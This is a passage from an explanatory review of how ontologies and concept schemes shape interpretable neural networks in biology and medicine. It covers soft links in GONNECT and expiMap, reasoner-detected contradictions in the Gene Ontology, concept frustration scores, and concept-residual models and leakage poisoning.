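The network's design may matter too. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) examined graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, and found that heavily disturbing a graph of biomedical knowledge left their results largely unchanged. After further tests on artificial data for which the graph was clearly informative, and on imperfect graphs, it concluded that background knowledge can improve performance significantly, but only if the network's design suits the graph. In the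 November 2025 preprint *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, P-NET's developers acknowledge that researchers still know little about which datasets suit biologically informed networks.

Another autoencoder, expiMap, provides some evidence that missing terms can matter. In *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*, Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023) used it to place new blood cells on a map of healthy ones. Each of its internal units stands for a "gene program", such as a Reactome pathway, and helps to rebuild the activity of that program's genes. Some of the new cells had received interferon-beta, a signalling protein that provokes a strong immune response, and expiMap correctly kept them apart from the untreated cells. When the researchers removed the five programs that best distinguished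 the two groups and retrained the model, it wrongly mixed treated cells with healthy ones. This is consistent with the model relying on those programs, though removing five other programs of similar size would have been a useful comparison.

### Links that the ontology lacks

In an ordinary ontology-wired network, a link missing from the ontology has a weight of 0 forever. Lieftinck's second model, GONNECT-SL, also allows "soft links" between any units in neighbouring layers, but penalises them:

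loss = reconstruction error + α × average size of the soft links' weights

The network is fully connected if α is 0 and keeps only the ontology's links if α is infinite. The penalty uses absolute values, which keeps most soft links close to 0. Suppose a link missing from the ontology should have a weight of 0.3, and giving it weight w leaves an error of (0.3 − w)² and adds a penalty of λ × |w|. The best value is then w = 0.3 − λ/2, or 0 if λ is at least 0.6. Training gives the link a weight of 0.2 if λ is 0.2 but sets it to 0 if λ is 0.6, even though the correct weight is 0.3 in both cases.

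Lieftinck chose α so that the model would use as few soft links as possible while performing about as well as a fully connected network. Only 174 soft links, or 0.005% of those available, had an absolute weight above 0.01. These were enough to make GONNECT-SL better at reconstructing the data than the versions without soft links.

One link the model learned was certainly right. It connects "positive regulation of epithelial to mesenchymal transition" (the transition makes cells more mobile) to "tissue development". The Gene Ontology contains this relation, but Lieftinck had lost it while condensing the ontology.

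Other links are harder to interpret. The ten strongest soft links from genes all involved ERAD, a process cells use to break down misfolded proteins. Some of the genes have a role in the response to misfolded proteins, so their links are plausible. Others are involved in cholesterol transport, insulin sensitivity or the formation of fibrils, and are less likely to belong.

A simpler explanation for why so many links gathered in one place is that the model may have used almost empty units to carry signals the rest of the network couldn't. The terms that received the most soft links initially had very few incoming links, and ERAD had just one gene in the dataset. The unit would still be called ERAD but, like a leaky concept value, it would carry much other information too. Lieftinck notes this possible bias, and also that most of the strong soft links involve terms related to cancer, which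 may just reflect the tumour data.

In expiMap, a soft link adds a gene to a program. Lotfollahi and colleagues trained the model without B cells, a type of immune cell, and without two programs related to them. When they later introduced B cells, they gave the model a unit for the B-cell receptor signalling program. The unit ended up using 84 genes, 66 of them already in the program. Nine of the other 18 were known from a separate statistical test to be B-cell markers.

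The researchers count this as enriching incomplete knowledge. But a marker is a gene that is more active in B cells than in other cells, and it may have no part in receptor signalling. A learned link shows that adding the gene helped the model reconstruct the data, usually because the gene's activity varies with the rest of the program. A Gene Ontology curator would need evidence of what the gene product does before adding an annotation.

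The number of links a model adds also depends on its settings. *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data* notes that expiMap's default settings, used for most of the demonstrations in the original paper, don't let it add genes to existing programs. To switch on soft links, which allow these additions, its researchers raised the penalty in steps until more than 95% of the genes were inactive. A different threshold would have produced a longer or shorter list of proposed links.

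Researchers could run a fairer test by hiding many known links and counting how many the model recovers and how many false links it adds. They could also train a model on an old release of the Gene Ontology and check which of the links it learned appear in later releases. Neither test would prove that a particular new link is real, but both would show how far to trust the list of such links when choosing experiments.

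### What the labelled units show

Without soft links, the wiring guarantees that only the genes below a unit in the ontology can affect it. In GONNECT, the unit for cholesterol metabolism distinguished cancers of the liver and adrenal gland from the rest, as expected, since both organs process a lot of cholesterol. But other expected patterns did not appear, and the signs of the units' activities varied arbitrarily between training runs, so a negative value didn't mean that a process was suppressed. Lieftinck points out that there is no record of how active each process was in each tumour, so nobody can check the units directly.

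A unit can also look important because of its position in the network. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every gene predicted the outcome perfectly. Some units still consistently received much higher importance scores than others, which only the wiring could explain. They then trained it on the real gene data with the patients' outcomes shuffled, so that there was nothing to learn. The network's predictions were no better than chance, but its importance scores still had a correlation of 0.48 with those from the real outcomes.

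The ontology can therefore affect a network's explanations even if it hardly affects its predictions. Well-connected units tend to get high importance scores, and a unit may be well connected because biologists have studied its genes more. If editors added a batch of mistaken links below a term, its unit's importance score could rise even though the patients and the model's accuracy stayed the same.

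Esser-Skala and Fortelny correct for this by comparing each unit's score with its score under shuffled outcomes. The unit for the androgen receptor, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, still stood out. But TP53, a much-studied cancer gene, scored lower than its position alone would predict. The correction also made the results more specific to each disease. Correlations between the scores for four cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. Of the 25 models of this kind they reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly, and only one had had its explanations compared with those from shuffled outcomes.

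Without such controls, a wrong explanation can easily be mistaken for a right one. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* observes that interpretations often confirm relations biologists already knew, and that researchers then present this as evidence that the model is biologically plausible. But a network wired after existing knowledge will tend to highlight that knowledge anyway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that several common methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks.

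Accuracy is therefore a poor way to check a correction to the ontology. Suppose a network's wiring includes the link from transcription factor activity to transcription that Gene Ontology editors removed in 2011. If its builders retrained it without the link and found the same accuracy, this would not show that the link had been right. They would learn more by training both versions many times and comparing the importance scores. If the unit for transcription consistently lost its importance without the link, any earlier conclusion about transcription would have depended on the editors' mistake.

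## Can contradictions between known concepts reveal a fault in the scheme?

A mistaken link in an ontology hardly affects a network's accuracy, so people checking the ontology need another way to find it. They can work out what the links imply and look for implications that contradict each other or known biology. A contradiction proves that something is wrong, though the error may not be in the scheme, and many faults never cause a contradiction.

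### What follows from the links

Ontology editors write many of their definitions and links as axioms, statements precise enough for a program called a reasoner to draw conclusions from. The axioms most useful for finding mistakes declare two categories disjoint, meaning nothing can belong to both. If editors have declared diseases and phenotypes (observable traits) disjoint and someone places a term under both, the reasoner concludes that nothing could fall under that term.

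Slater, Gkoutos and Hoehndorf (2020), in *Towards semantic interoperability*, looked for such impossible terms by merging nine core ontologies from the OBO Foundry. They found 636. One was "MAP kinase activity", which is what a well-known family of enzymes does. The reasoner ruled it out in four steps:

1. MAP kinase activity is a molecular function, and so a continuant, something that exists as a whole at any one moment.
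2. It is also part of the MAPK cascade, which occurs inside a cell. Only an occurrent, something that unfolds over time, can occur in anything.
3. Any part of an occurrent must itself be an occurrent.
4. Nothing is both a continuant and an occurrent, so there can be no MAP kinase activity.

Cells do contain working MAP kinases, so at least one axiom must be wrong. The reasoner can list a minimal set of axioms that produces the contradiction, but it cannot determine which one to give up. Slater and colleagues wrote a program that looks for axioms whose removal would resolve many contradictions at once. Removing two axioms made all 636 terms possible again, and one of those axioms, which concerns a very abstract category, accounted for 599 of the terms. However, they warn that this axiom may be correct even though removing it resolves so many contradictions. They suggest that editors could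 instead replace "part of" with "participates in" in some of the other axioms.

The contradiction did not show up in the Gene Ontology alone because its editors had imported the relation "occurs in" from another ontology without the axiom that restricts it to occurrents. When Slater and colleagues added a repaired version of the core to each ontology in the wider OBO set, they found over 312,000 different impossible terms, including about 8,900 obsolete ones that editors had made impossible on purpose. Removing 117 axioms would have resolved all the contradictions.

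A reasoner can also derive a statement that is false but not impossible. Gene Ontology's *Representation of binding to a chemical entity as molecular function* (2013) gives a template for defining binding terms, in which "X binding" means any binding that has some X as its input. The editors took their descriptions of chemicals from ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals that also lists roles they may have, such as "drug" or "hormone". This led to a mistake about ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for much of a cell's work:

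1. ATP binding is any binding that has ATP as its input.
2. Drug binding is any binding that has a drug as its input.
3. By its imported role, ATP is a drug.
4. Every case of ATP binding is therefore a case of drug binding.

Under the inheritance rule, every protein annotated to ATP binding would also count as a drug-binding protein, although most of them bind ATP that the cell has made. Carbon and colleagues explain that a chemical may have the roles ChEBI gives it, whereas a link in the Gene Ontology must hold in every case. The editors therefore decided to stop using these roles to derive links between terms.

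A reasoner has no grounds for rejecting the ATP conclusion unless someone has already recorded, as an axiom, that the combination is impossible. Without that axiom, someone has to read the conclusion and know that it is wrong.

### Genes in unlikely places

One way to record such prohibitions is to restrict terms to certain organisms. In *Formalization of taxon-based constraints to detect inconsistencies in annotation and ontology development* (2010), Deegan, Dimmer and Mungall restricted "lactation" to mammals, for example, and wrote a program that checks for violations every week. It found ten annotations linking fruit-fly proteins to photosynthesis or bacterial flagella. These came from weak automatic matches between the proteins and short domains (segments that recur in many proteins).

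The program also exposed an ambiguous term. Curators had applied "sensory perception" to bacterial proteins that detect conditions outside the cell. The definition seemed to allow this, but the term was classified under "cognition", which editors intended for nervous systems. The editors added a sentence to the definition, and the source database dropped the bacterial annotations.

*Term Matrix* (Wood, Carbon and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to pairs of processes. Its tool counts the genes annotated to both processes in a pair. Related processes, such as transcription and chromatin organisation, share many genes, while unrelated ones, such as protein folding and transfer RNA processing, share few or none. If a pair shares only a few genes, curators read the evidence for each one. If the annotations look right, they check the ontology's links. After correcting any errors, they can turn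 a pair with no shared genes into a rule that flags any gene later annotated to both. They have written 107 such rules.

One flagged gene was Pdgfb, which makes part of a growth hormone. Curators had annotated it both to DNA replication and to the organisation of the cell's internal skeleton. Carbon and colleagues report that the original experiment had measured DNA synthesis only as a sign that cells were multiplying, so the DNA replication annotation was wrong.

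Wood and colleagues counted their corrections by source:

| Source of the error | Corrections | Annotations affected |
|---|---|---|
| A curator's annotation | 289 | 289 |
| An automatic mapping from another database | 98 | Over 380,000, with some mappings uncounted |
| An inference from a protein's evolutionary family | 14 | 1,818 |
| A link in the ontology | 19 | Over 2 million |

Faulty links made up about 5% of the corrections but more than 80% of the affected annotations counted. Someone who finds a single odd gene should therefore suspect its annotation first, but correcting a link usually does far more good.

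A flagged gene can also be correctly annotated. For example, the fission yeast protein Noc3 helps both copy DNA and process ribosomal RNA. The rules allow exceptions for single genes, gene families, and genes that also fall under a third term. Wood and colleagues hope some violations will draw attention to new biology.

The same kind of test can show that a model's predictions are wrong before anyone knows the right answers. *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* (Tawfiq, Kulmanov and Hoehndorf, 2026) checked whether all the functions assigned to one bacterium's proteins could belong to a single organism. They ran seven prediction methods on 1,000 bacterial genomes. One method produced consistent results for 361 genomes, and the other six for none. Some methods assigned bacteria functions found only in plants.

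The curated annotations of four out of six well-studied bacteria also contained violations, for three different reasons. One protein had an annotation to "pellicle" that cited a paper which never mentions the pellicle. Another had an annotation to a type of gene regulation that the ontology wrongly reserved for viruses, since *E. coli* uses it too. A third annotation, which said that a protein from the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* stops immune cells from multiplying, was correct. The check flagged it because it assumed that a protein acts only within its own organism, but these immune cells belong to the infected person.

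### Features that nobody named

All these tests require people to know which combinations are suspicious. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for clashes between people's concepts and the features a model learned without labels.

They illustrate the idea with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances can shrink. On a globe of radius 1, someone on the equator is 1.57 from each pole, measured along the surface. Halfway to the centre, both distances are 0.79, measured along a sphere of radius 0.5. The traveller's scheme has no concept of depth, so he can't make sense of both distances shrinking at once.

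Parisini and colleagues call a hidden feature frustrating if it relates to two known concepts in a way that contradicts how those two relate to each other. The name comes from physics, where three magnets in a triangle are called frustrated if each has to point the opposite way from the other two, since no arrangement satisfies every pair.

They find hidden features with a sparse autoencoder. A large pretrained model turns each text or image into a list of numbers, called its activations. The autoencoder converts these into the values of many features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations. Each feature has a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder multiplies by the feature's value and adds to the total. Training minimises

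loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature values

The second term keeps most of the values at zero, so that a few features have to account for each input. Researchers don't specify what the features should mean. They usually name a feature by collecting inputs that activate it and asking a language model what those inputs have in common, as *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are particularly good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at detecting concepts that people already have in mind.

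### The frustration score

The bottleneck model in this method computes each known concept as a weighted sum of the activations, so each known concept has a direction too. To compare two directions, Parisini and colleagues train a reference classifier to predict the answer straight from the activations, and look at how its prediction changes along each direction. They don't use the angle between the directions because two directions could be close in ways that don't matter for the task.

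Let p be the classifier's probability for "yes", and let g be its gradient, which records how the log-odds of "yes" change with each activation. For two directions u and v,

⟨u, v⟩ = average of p(1 − p) × (g·u) × (g·v)

similarity(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / √(⟨u, u⟩ × ⟨v, v⟩)

Here g·u is how much a small step along u changes the log-odds. The average covers only borderline cases, those with p between 0.2 and 0.8. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and is high if steps in the two directions change the prediction the same way in the same cases.

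Let z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let s₁ and s₂ be a hidden feature's similarities to them. The two concepts and the feature are frustrated if z and s₁ × s₂ have opposite signs, and their score is then the absolute value of s₁ × s₂. Each pair of concepts gets its highest score across all hidden features, or 0 if no feature frustrates it. The overall score is the average across pairs.

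Suppose two known concepts have a similarity z of −0.2, and a hidden feature has similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to them. The product of the feature's two similarities is 0.35. Because this product is positive and z is negative, the feature is frustrating and scores 0.35. If z were 0.2, the same feature would fit the known concepts and score 0.

Geometry limits how high the score can go. Two directions that are both close to a third can't point in nearly opposite ways, so a pair can score at most (1 − |z|)/2. The limit is 0.4 for z = −0.2 and only 0.2 for z = −0.6, so similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 could not occur together with z = −0.6. This is a problem for a warning signal, because the pairs whose relation people are surest of, like the traveller's two distances, can produce only low scores.

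Frustration also differs from a logical contradiction, because all three relations can be true at once. For example, people run their sprinklers less when it rains, so rain and sprinklers tend not to occur together, but both go with wet grass. Wet grass would be a frustrating feature for someone who knew only about rain and sprinklers. But those two concepts might be enough to predict whether the lawn is slippery.

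The score also depends on the choice of autoencoder. It uses the most frustrating feature, so adding features to the list can raise it but never lower it. The features may also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a standard autoencoder on artificial data with known features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its directions matched the true ones at 0.98 with about 3,000 features, but at only 0.37 with about 12,000. They improved consistency between training runs by calculating the feature values separately for each input. A frustrating feature that keeps reappearing after retraining is better evidence of a missing concept than one that appears once.

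### When frustration is impossible

The score also depends on the reference classifier. If there is only one borderline case, each direction has a single effect on the prediction, so the similarity of any two directions is 1 if their effects have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The two known concepts must then match each other if the hidden feature matches both or neither, and differ if it matches only one. In every case z equals s₁ × s₂, so the matrix of similarities has rank one and frustration is impossible.

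The same is true for any number of cases if the classifier is linear, because its gradient is then the same everywhere. Frustration can arise only if the direction of the gradient varies between cases. Suppose there are two borderline cases with equal weight, and a small step in each direction changes the log-odds in these proportions:

| Step along | Effect in case 1 | Effect in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
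| Known concept 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Known concept 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Hidden feature | 1 | 1 |

The similarity between the known concepts is (−3 − 3)/10 = −0.6. The hidden feature has a similarity of 2/√20 = 0.45 to each of them, so the score is 0.2, the highest possible for this pair.

The score therefore measures how the classifier's use of the concepts changes from case to case. A missing concept might cause such changes, as depth does for the traveller. But so could a nonlinear relationship between the known concepts and the answer, or chance effects of training.

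### What a hidden concept does to accuracy

Parisini and colleagues also derived a formula for the best accuracy that any classifier can reach from the true values of the known concepts. They assume that the concepts follow a joint normal distribution, and that the answer is "yes" when a weighted sum of known and hidden concepts, plus noise, is above 0. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(R/U)

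R is the variance of the part of the sum that the known concepts can predict, and U is the variance of the rest. R has three components:

R = T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃

T₁ is the signal from the known concepts themselves. T₂ is positive if the hidden concepts tend to push the answer the same way as the known ones, and negative if they tend to push it the other way. T₃ is the part of the hidden concepts' signal that can be recovered from the known concepts.

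With one known and one hidden concept, each with a weight of 1, a variance of 1 for the known concept and a covariance of c between the two, R is 1 + 2c + c², or (1 + c)². If U is 1, the results are:

| Covariance c | R | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 75% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 65% |

In the last row, the effects of the two concepts tend to cancel out, because a high value of the known concept makes "yes" more likely but usually comes with a low value of the hidden one.

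This loss of accuracy comes from cancellation. It can't come from frustration, because the example has only one known concept and frustration requires a pair. With two known concepts, a frustrating hidden concept can either help or hurt. Suppose the known concepts each have a variance and weight of 1 and a covariance of −0.2, and the hidden concept has covariances of 0.7 and 0.5 with them. If U is 1, the best accuracy is 87% when the hidden concept has a weight of 1 and 60% when its weight is −1, even though the covariances are the same. It would be 79% if the hidden concept were unrelated to the known ones.

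### Tests on artificial data

Parisini and colleagues simulated 600 datasets with 50 concepts each, of which 10 to 40 were known. In a third of the datasets, the hidden concepts were independent of the known ones. In another third, they fitted the relations between the known concepts, and in the rest they were frustrating.

| Hidden concepts | Accuracy of unconstrained network | Accuracy of bottleneck | Frustration score |
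|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 93.5% | 78.3% | 0.016 |
| Consistent | 93.6% | 71.8% | 0.028 |
| Frustrating | 93.6% | 69.9% | 0.037 |

The score was significantly higher for frustrating concepts than in either of the other conditions, while a version based on ordinary angles did not reliably distinguish the conditions. The bottleneck was also least accurate with frustrating concepts.

But the formula does not explain these accuracies. T₂ did not differ reliably between the conditions, and T₃ is zero for independent concepts and can't be negative for the others. So the formula gives no reason to expect the bottleneck to do best with independent concepts, as it did. A likelier cause is errors in detecting the known concepts, which the formula doesn't account for. The bottleneck's mean squared error on those concepts was about 2 in the independent condition, 41 in the consistent one and 64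 in the frustrating one.

A deeper problem with the scores is that a perfect reference classifier would give 0 in all three conditions. In these datasets, the answer depends on a weighted sum of normally distributed concepts, and the activations are weighted sums of the same concepts plus noise, so the gradient of the best possible classifier always points in the same direction. The small differences in the table must therefore come from the trained classifiers' shortcomings. Frustrating concepts do seem to affect those shortcomings, but a builder could not rely on this with a better classifier.

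The traveller's world avoids this problem because its task is not linear. Models had to predict whether a buried treasure lay within a certain distance of a fixed point, from only the distances to the two poles. Over 50 simulations of each world, the average frustration score was 0.198 for a round Earth and 0.126 for a flat one, where depth doesn't affect the other distances. The difference was statistically significant, but the flat Earth should have had almost no frustration.

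The round Earth also lacked the intended pattern. The simulation buried treasure at all depths, and the distances to both poles fall as depth increases. The two distances are strongly negatively correlated at any one depth, but their correlation across the whole dataset works out to about +0.14. The three concepts are therefore consistent overall, which makes it hard to attribute the higher score to the contradiction the example was designed to show.

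### Sarcastic headlines and seabirds

Two further tests used real data. The first was to detect sarcasm in about 28,000 news headlines, using positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts. When one is high, the other tends to be low, but the hidden concept, intensity of sentiment, rises with both. The second was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, which tend to occur together. The hidden concept was a solid wing pattern, which is more common in birds with white upperparts but less common in birds with a gull-like shape.

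For each task, the researchers trained one bottleneck on the two known concepts and another on all three. They then compared the frustration scores of the original pair.

| Task | Score with two concepts | Score with three | Accuracy with two | Accuracy with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gull or tern | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Adding the hidden concept reduced the score in both tasks, with p = 0.0488 each time. The p-values are identical because the test compared only ten pairs of results, one for each way of dividing the data, so it can produce only certain values, of which 0.0488 is the highest below 0.05. The ten divisions also share most of their training data, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. For sarcasm, the typical difference in score was only 0.003, so a few divisions must account for most of the gap between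 the averages. The gains in accuracy were not statistically significant.

The researchers had also chosen each hidden concept because they knew it was frustrating. Their results suggest that adding such a concept lowers the score, but not that the score would have helped anyone find it. They could have checked whether adding an equally useful concept that was not frustrating lowered the score just as much. A more convincing test would be to hide concepts at random from a larger scheme, then ask people to identify them from the most frustrating features.

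### Faults without a contradiction

The simulations also include a fault that the frustration score doesn't detect. Independent hidden concepts produced the lowest score, yet the bottleneck was 15 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained network. A missing concept unrelated to the known ones can't disturb the relations between them, however much it matters to the answer. Comparing the bottleneck's accuracy with the unconstrained network's is a better way to find such a concept.

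Many faults in ontologies also cause no contradiction. SNOMED CT's misplaced entry for a scan with contrast dye is one example. A term for a process that doesn't exist may not cause one either, especially if no gene has been filed under it.

Contradictions reveal that a term needs splitting only if some rule allows one of its senses and excludes the other. This happened with "sensory perception" because one of its senses included bacteria. "Methylated histone binding" covered both proteins that read a methyl tag and proteins that remove it. A rule about species or about which processes share genes would not have separated them, because both kinds can work in the same cells and on the same histones.

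A check can also fail because the people who write the rules share the curators' mistake. Biologists long believed that a group of proteins called Elongator attaches acetyl groups to histones. Wood and colleagues explain that the assays behind this belief turned out to be misleading, and that Elongator actually modifies transfer RNA. While biologists held the belief, an annotation to histone acetylation would have agreed with everything else they thought they knew about Elongator, and it took new experiments to show that the annotation was wrong.

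## Can a model carry what the scheme leaves out and propose the repair?

After people notice a gap in a concept scheme, it may remain until someone defines the missing concept and labels enough examples of it. In the meantime, builders can add a residual channel that lets information outside the scheme reach the model's prediction. This can restore most of the lost accuracy, but it can also leave the named concepts with no effect on the prediction.

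### How named concepts go idle

With a residual channel, the bottleneck formula becomes

ŷ = f(g(x), r(x))

where g(x) is the list of named concept values and r(x) is a list of unlabelled numbers computed from the same input. Human labels tie g to the concepts, but r is free to record anything that improves the answer.

In the referral example, r needs to record only swelling, but it could record how many of the three signs the patient has. The final layer could then ignore spurs and narrowing and still be right about every patient, so a radiologist's corrections to either concept would never change the recommendation. Training the final layer on true concept values doesn't prevent this, because the layer does equally well with either version of r.

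Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tested whether a model uses its concepts by replacing their values with those from a randomly chosen picture. If the answer depends on the concepts, accuracy should drop sharply. In one task, the model sorts photographs into 100 classes, and the only concepts are 20 broader groups of five classes each, so knowing the group perfectly gives only 20% accuracy. In another, the model grades knee x-rays, and the ten concepts are almost sufficient.

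| Task | Model | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 classes | Ordinary residual | 60% | 72% | 59% |
| 100 classes | Residual kept separate | 60% | 83% | 8% |
| Knee x-rays | No residual | 69% | 96% | 39% |
| Knee x-rays | Ordinary residual | 72% | 78% | 67% |
| Knee x-rays | Residual kept separate | 67% | 94% | 40% |

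In the first task, the ordinary residual made the model far more accurate, but random concepts lowered its accuracy by only one point. True concepts still raised it by 12 points, so a builder who tested only accurate corrections could easily have missed how little effect wrong ones had. A correct group can probably decide between two classes that are about equally likely, while a wrong one mostly favours classes that the residual already makes very unlikely.

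The ordinary residual did worse on the x-rays. It raised accuracy by three points before corrections, but after them the model was 18 points less accurate than the plain bottleneck. The scheme left out almost nothing for the residual to add, so the residual largely duplicated the concepts.

It isn't always a fault when a model barely uses its concepts, though. Zabounidis and colleagues also used bird photographs with noisy concept labels. On these, even the plain bottleneck did worse with the recorded labels (37%) than with its own predictions (47%). The model with an ordinary residual reached 76% and made little use of the concepts, which seems reasonable if the labels are that poor.

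### Two ways to keep corrections effective

The separated residual in the table comes from a penalty on the mutual information between the concepts and r. In the referral example, the penalty is 0 if r records only swelling, because swelling is independent of the other signs. If r records the number of signs, it shares 0.81 bits with spurs and narrowing, so training favours an r that records only swelling. Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for a large network. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict r from the concepts, and penalised the model according to how much better the predictions fitted r from the same input than r from other inputs.

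A simpler penalty on correlation is not enough. Suppose r records whether exactly one of spurs and narrowing is present. It isn't correlated with either sign, but the two signs together determine it. On bird photographs with a complete set of concepts, models with only correlations removed still had an accuracy of 60% or 61% with random concepts, compared with 19% under the mutual information penalty.

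In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) extended the work to five datasets and concluded that the penalty restores the model's reliance on its concepts without sacrificing predictive performance. The 2023 results were slightly less favourable. The penalty lowered performance by three points on birds with complete concepts and by five on x-rays before any corrections. That loss may still be acceptable if someone will be correcting the model.

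A missing concept is often related to the known ones, however, and a model can make use of the relation. The residual stochastic bottleneck, which Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced, does this by updating r whenever a person corrects a concept. For each picture, the model estimates not only a score for every concept and residual unit but also how the errors in those scores go together. With one concept and one residual unit, the update is

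new r = old r + (covariance / variance of the concept's score) × (corrected score − predicted score)

Suppose a smudge on an x-ray makes both spurs and swelling look present. The model gives spurs a score of 2, with a variance of 1. This score has a covariance of 0.4 with r, which records swelling. The radiologist lowers the spurs score by 5, to −3, so the score for r falls by 0.4 × 5 = 2. Her correction also partly corrects the estimate of swelling, although the scheme has no term for it.

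Marcou and colleagues tested this on incomplete concept sets by cutting the concepts for 200 bird species from 112 to 22, and those for 50 kinds of animal from 85 to 9. Before corrections, the accuracies were:

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic bottleneck without a residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Stochastic bottleneck with a residual | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Unconstrained network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
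| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised the residual model's accuracy above 90%. The linear classifier could not match that with the same true concepts, so the residual was still contributing something useful.

These results depend partly on a training term that penalises wrong answers when every concept has its true value, similar to the one Espinosa Zarlenga uses to encourage benign leakage. When Marcou and colleagues left this term out and increased the residual from 20 units to 500, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy. They also warn that the model may learn only weak links between errors in the concepts and errors in the residual. Correcting a concept would then barely change r.

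### When the channel misleads

A person's corrections are most valuable when the input is unusual, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. But a residual channel can also go wrong on such inputs, and correcting the concepts may not repair it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) named this problem leakage poisoning in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

Suppose the referral model adds spurs, narrowing and r, and refers the patient for surgery if the total is above 1.5. In training, r was always close to 0 or 1, but noise in a new image pushes it to 3. The radiologist sees neither spurs nor narrowing and sets both to 0. The total is still 3, so the model refers a patient who has at most one sign. A plain bottleneck would avoid this, because once she has set every concept, the final layer receives the same numbers as it would for a clear image.

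Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared eight concept-based designs, including their own, on six image tasks. They added specks of noise to the test pictures and corrected randomly chosen concepts. These are some of the accuracies for birds with about a quarter of the usual concepts:

| Model | Clear, no corrections | Clear, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
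| Plain bottleneck | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| Bottleneck with unlabelled units | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
| MixCEM (the proposed remedy) | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 90.4% |

On noisy pictures, corrections did help the two ordinary designs with a bypass, but left them 35 to 55 points below the plain bottleneck. In a face-recognition task, correcting all six concepts only raised the model with unlabelled units from 10.7% to 10.9%. But the damage varies a lot between tasks. After corrections, another residual design reached 76% on noisy pictures of animals but only 18% on noisy pictures of birds.

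The researchers propose, as a minimum standard, that once a person has corrected some concepts, such a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those concepts. On the bird task, they estimate that this classifier would be 87.6% accurate if it knew every listed concept. MixCEM meets the standard here, while the two designs with an ordinary bypass fall far short.

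MixCEM represents each concept by the sum of a fixed part, which is the same for every picture, and a part that depends on the picture:

representation = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × picture-dependent part

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept, and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. The model keeps 92% of the picture-dependent part when p is 0.99, 53% when p is 0.9, and none when p is 0.5. Noise tends to make the concept predictions less certain, so the bypass mostly closes when it is likely to mislead. Training also penalises errors the model makes with only the fixed parts and the true concept values, which prepares it to work without the bypass.

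This remedy makes a poor prediction easier to correct, but it doesn't prevent one. On noisy pictures of birds, MixCEM was right only 11.6% of the time before anyone intervened. The remedy also depends on the model's predictions being uncertain for unfamiliar inputs. The researchers got similar improvements with blurred and distorted pictures, but a gap in the scheme may not cause uncertainty. If a robot has feet of a new shape, a detector may rule out all six listed shapes with high confidence, and the bypass would stay open.

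### From an unnamed number to a concept

A residual channel leaves the concept scheme as incomplete as before. To repair the scheme, someone has to find out what the channel carries and turn it into a category people can use.

One way to find a candidate is to compare cases that have the same listed concepts but different values of r. In the referral example, a radiologist could take patients who have spurs but no narrowing and compare those with the highest r to those with the lowest. If she used all patients instead, and r also recorded spurs, the two groups would differ in spurs as well as swelling. A feature with a high frustration score would be another candidate. Marcou and colleagues suggest that how errors in named concepts relate to errors in residual units could help people infer what the units mean, but leave this for future work.

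Builders can also try to automate the naming. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, from 2024, adds residual directions to carry the missing information, then tries to match them to further concepts that people can understand. If the possible names come from a fixed list, the closest one may still be wrong. A direction that carries swelling might be matched to "inflammation" because "swelling" wasn't on the list. As with the links that GONNECT and expiMap learned, a direction may improve predictions without corresponding to anything real.

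A name therefore needs to be tested with people who haven't seen how the model uses it. Suppose two radiologists receive a written definition of swelling and 100 new images, and each finds swelling in half of them. By chance they would agree on about 50 images. If they agree on 90, the definition is clear enough to use. But r also has to match their labels. If it matches on only 55 images, the radiologists' concept is usable but isn't what r records. r might instead record a mark left by one hospital's scanner.

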